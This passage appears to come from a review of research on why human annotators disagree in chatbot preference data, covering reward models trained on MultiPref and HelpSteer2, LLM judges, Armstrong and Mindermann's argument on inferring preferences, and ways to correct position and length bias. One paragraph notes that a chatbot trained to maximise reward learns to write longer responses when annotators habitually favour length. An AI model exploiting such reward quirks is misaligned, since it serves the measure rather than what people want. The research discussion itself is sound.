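Zhang and colleagues' data support a narrower claim than their conclusion that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than annotators' errors. They inferred why annotators disagreed from how the two responses differed, without asking the annotators. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement would last. Length, the most common source of disagreement, is also where a real taste is hardest to tell from a habit. When a prompt has several valid readings, two annotators may want the same thing from a chatbot and disagree only because they guessed differently about what the user meant.

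The researchers also trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained one version on the majority's choice for each pair and another on every annotator's choice. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the response it preferred in new pairs.

| Pairs | MultiPref, majority choice | MultiPref, every choice | HelpSteer2, majority choice | HelpSteer2, every choice |
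|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators saw a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Annotators were divided | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |

The models were about as confident when people disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every choice made them less confident about all pairs, not just the ones that divided people. A Bradley-Terry model can predict an even split by giving both responses the same reward, but these models hadn't learned which responses divide people.

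Zhang and colleagues then trained models that predict a mean and a spread of rewards for each response, much like distributional preference learning. That method assumes a person's rewards for two responses are unrelated, but they added a correlation between them during training. They scored each model by how often it ranked a random pair that annotators disagreed on as more divisive than a random pair they agreed on, where guessing would score 50%. The Bradley-Terry models scored 44 to 49%. The new model scored 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and predicted individual choices as accurately as Bradley-Terry. A model that predicted the full range of HelpSteer2 scores reached 65% but was slightly less accurate on choices.

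This is a modest improvement. Because each annotator judged a pair only once, the models learned to detect split votes rather than differences in values.

Language model judges have a similar problem. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that divided annotators and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. When annotators were divided and only one response complied with the request, the judge preferred that response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who adopted a cautious policy for contested requests would therefore see their model score worse on tests that use such judges, even though many annotators agreed with the policy.

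### Why behaviour can't separate reward from error

Every method for dividing disagreement into taste and noise assumes something about how people's preferences lead to their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can replace such assumptions.

A person can be described as a reward function together with a planner, the process that turns rewards into actions. An observer sees only the actions. If an annotator always picks the longer response, at least three combinations of a reward function and a planner fit those choices perfectly.

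| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Likes long responses | Picks the response with the higher reward |
| Has no preference | Picks the longer response whatever the rewards are |
| Dislikes long responses | Picks the response with the lower reward |

For any reward function, some planner reproduces the person's behaviour exactly, because the planner can ignore the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so repeated questions and records of who made each choice don't help identify the reward function.

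Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces any reward and planner that fit the person can also produce the person's behaviour, with one added step that runs the planner on the reward. A few more lines turn that behaviour into any of the three descriptions in the table, so the shortest program for each is almost as short as the shortest for any description that fits.

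The rule also can't reject a description of a person that reverses the sign of every reward in the true one. If the planner reverses the signs back, this description predicts the same behaviour and is barely more complicated.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that a sensible description is probably longer than the trivial ones, because it has to include how strong each of the person's biases is. For instance, reminding people of the last digits of their social security number changes what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the sensible description is longer, preferring simplicity would favour a wrong answer. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake.

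The argument has limits, some of which they point out. A program's length depends on the programming language, so their results hold only for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue informally that sensible descriptions are long, and they call this claim a conjecture. They also note that people constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, which suggests that humans share many normative assumptions. They hope that a small set of assumptions, combined with enough data, would be sufficient.

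Weak assumptions rule out a lot. If people choose what they like more often than what they dislike, the mirror image is impossible. Models that allow a negative λ similarly need to assume that most annotators are reliable. If nobody cares where a response appears on the screen, any effect of its position is an error. Economists can call betting on the worse ball a mistake because they assume that people want more money, and the students who stopped doing it gave that view some support. Length is a harder case because there is no such agreement about whether people should care about it.

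Asking people what they want only partly avoids the problem, because their answers are also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of the questions can change the answers. But a developer who assumes people are mostly sincere can still learn a lot from what they say.

Separating reward from error matters when a developer trains a chatbot to earn the highest reward possible. If the reward includes annotators' habit of clicking on longer responses, the chatbot will learn to write longer ones. A developer who only wants to predict annotators' choices doesn't need to make this distinction.

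### Four ways to treat disagreement

Researchers differ over whether developers should treat disagreement between annotators as noise, a difference in values, a sign that people have no preference, or something a better statistical model can handle.

Treating disagreement as noise works when one response is clearly better and mistakes are equally likely in either direction. In the small language studies described earlier, most of the disagreement between people would also have appeared if one person had answered twice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a practical reason to avoid conflicting data. Its reward models tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as text formatting, when trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences. Clearer instructions and verified labels improved the models on every benchmark the researchers used. However, a single reward model would learn poorly from contradictory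 preferences even if they were all sincere, so a developer who removes the conflict is choosing whose preferences to keep.

That choice is the main concern of people who see disagreement as a range of values. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that when several answers are acceptable, the way a developer combines judgments determines which of them the model learns about. Even methods designed for diversity can leave out acceptable answers if they end by selecting one target. This argument is most convincing for questions such as how to discipline a pet, an example from *Diverging Preferences*, and less so for broken output or ambiguous prompts. The argument also doesn't establish that individual preferences are strong enough to learn. In the largest careful test described in the previous section, adding personal differences to a shared reward model didn't improve its predictions.

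Ghafouri and colleagues think both sides assume too much, because an annotator may have no preference to average or represent. They would exclude answers that don't reflect a preference, or give them less weight, and use methods for plural values only on answers that pass consistency tests. Theirs is the only one of the four approaches in which developers check the data before choosing a model. But inconsistency alone doesn't justify excluding an answer. The students who varied their lottery choices on purpose would have failed a consistency test, as would anyone torn between honesty and kindness.

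Ghafouri and colleagues concede that richer noise models could in principle fit any structure in the inconsistencies, but object, as described earlier, that different kinds of answer need different treatment. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, is more optimistic. It traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation.

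Some recent methods follow that approach. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes logically inconsistent labels as errors, then models the remaining disagreement as a probability distribution over quality levels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on the share of annotators who chose each response, rather than on a single winner, using four datasets, including MultiPref and a version of HelpSteer2.

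A model can correct for a bias if the developer can vary its cause independently. For example, if annotators tend to choose the first response on the screen, the model can add a number b to the reward gap d when response A comes first and subtract b when A comes second. If A wins 69% of votes when it is first and 50% when it is second, then d + b is 0.8 and d − b is 0, so d and b are both 0.4. Without the bias, A would win 60% of votes.

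A developer can similarly estimate how much length affects annotators' choices by padding some responses and shortening others. The developer would still have to decide whether to keep that effect in the reward as something people want or subtract it as a habit.
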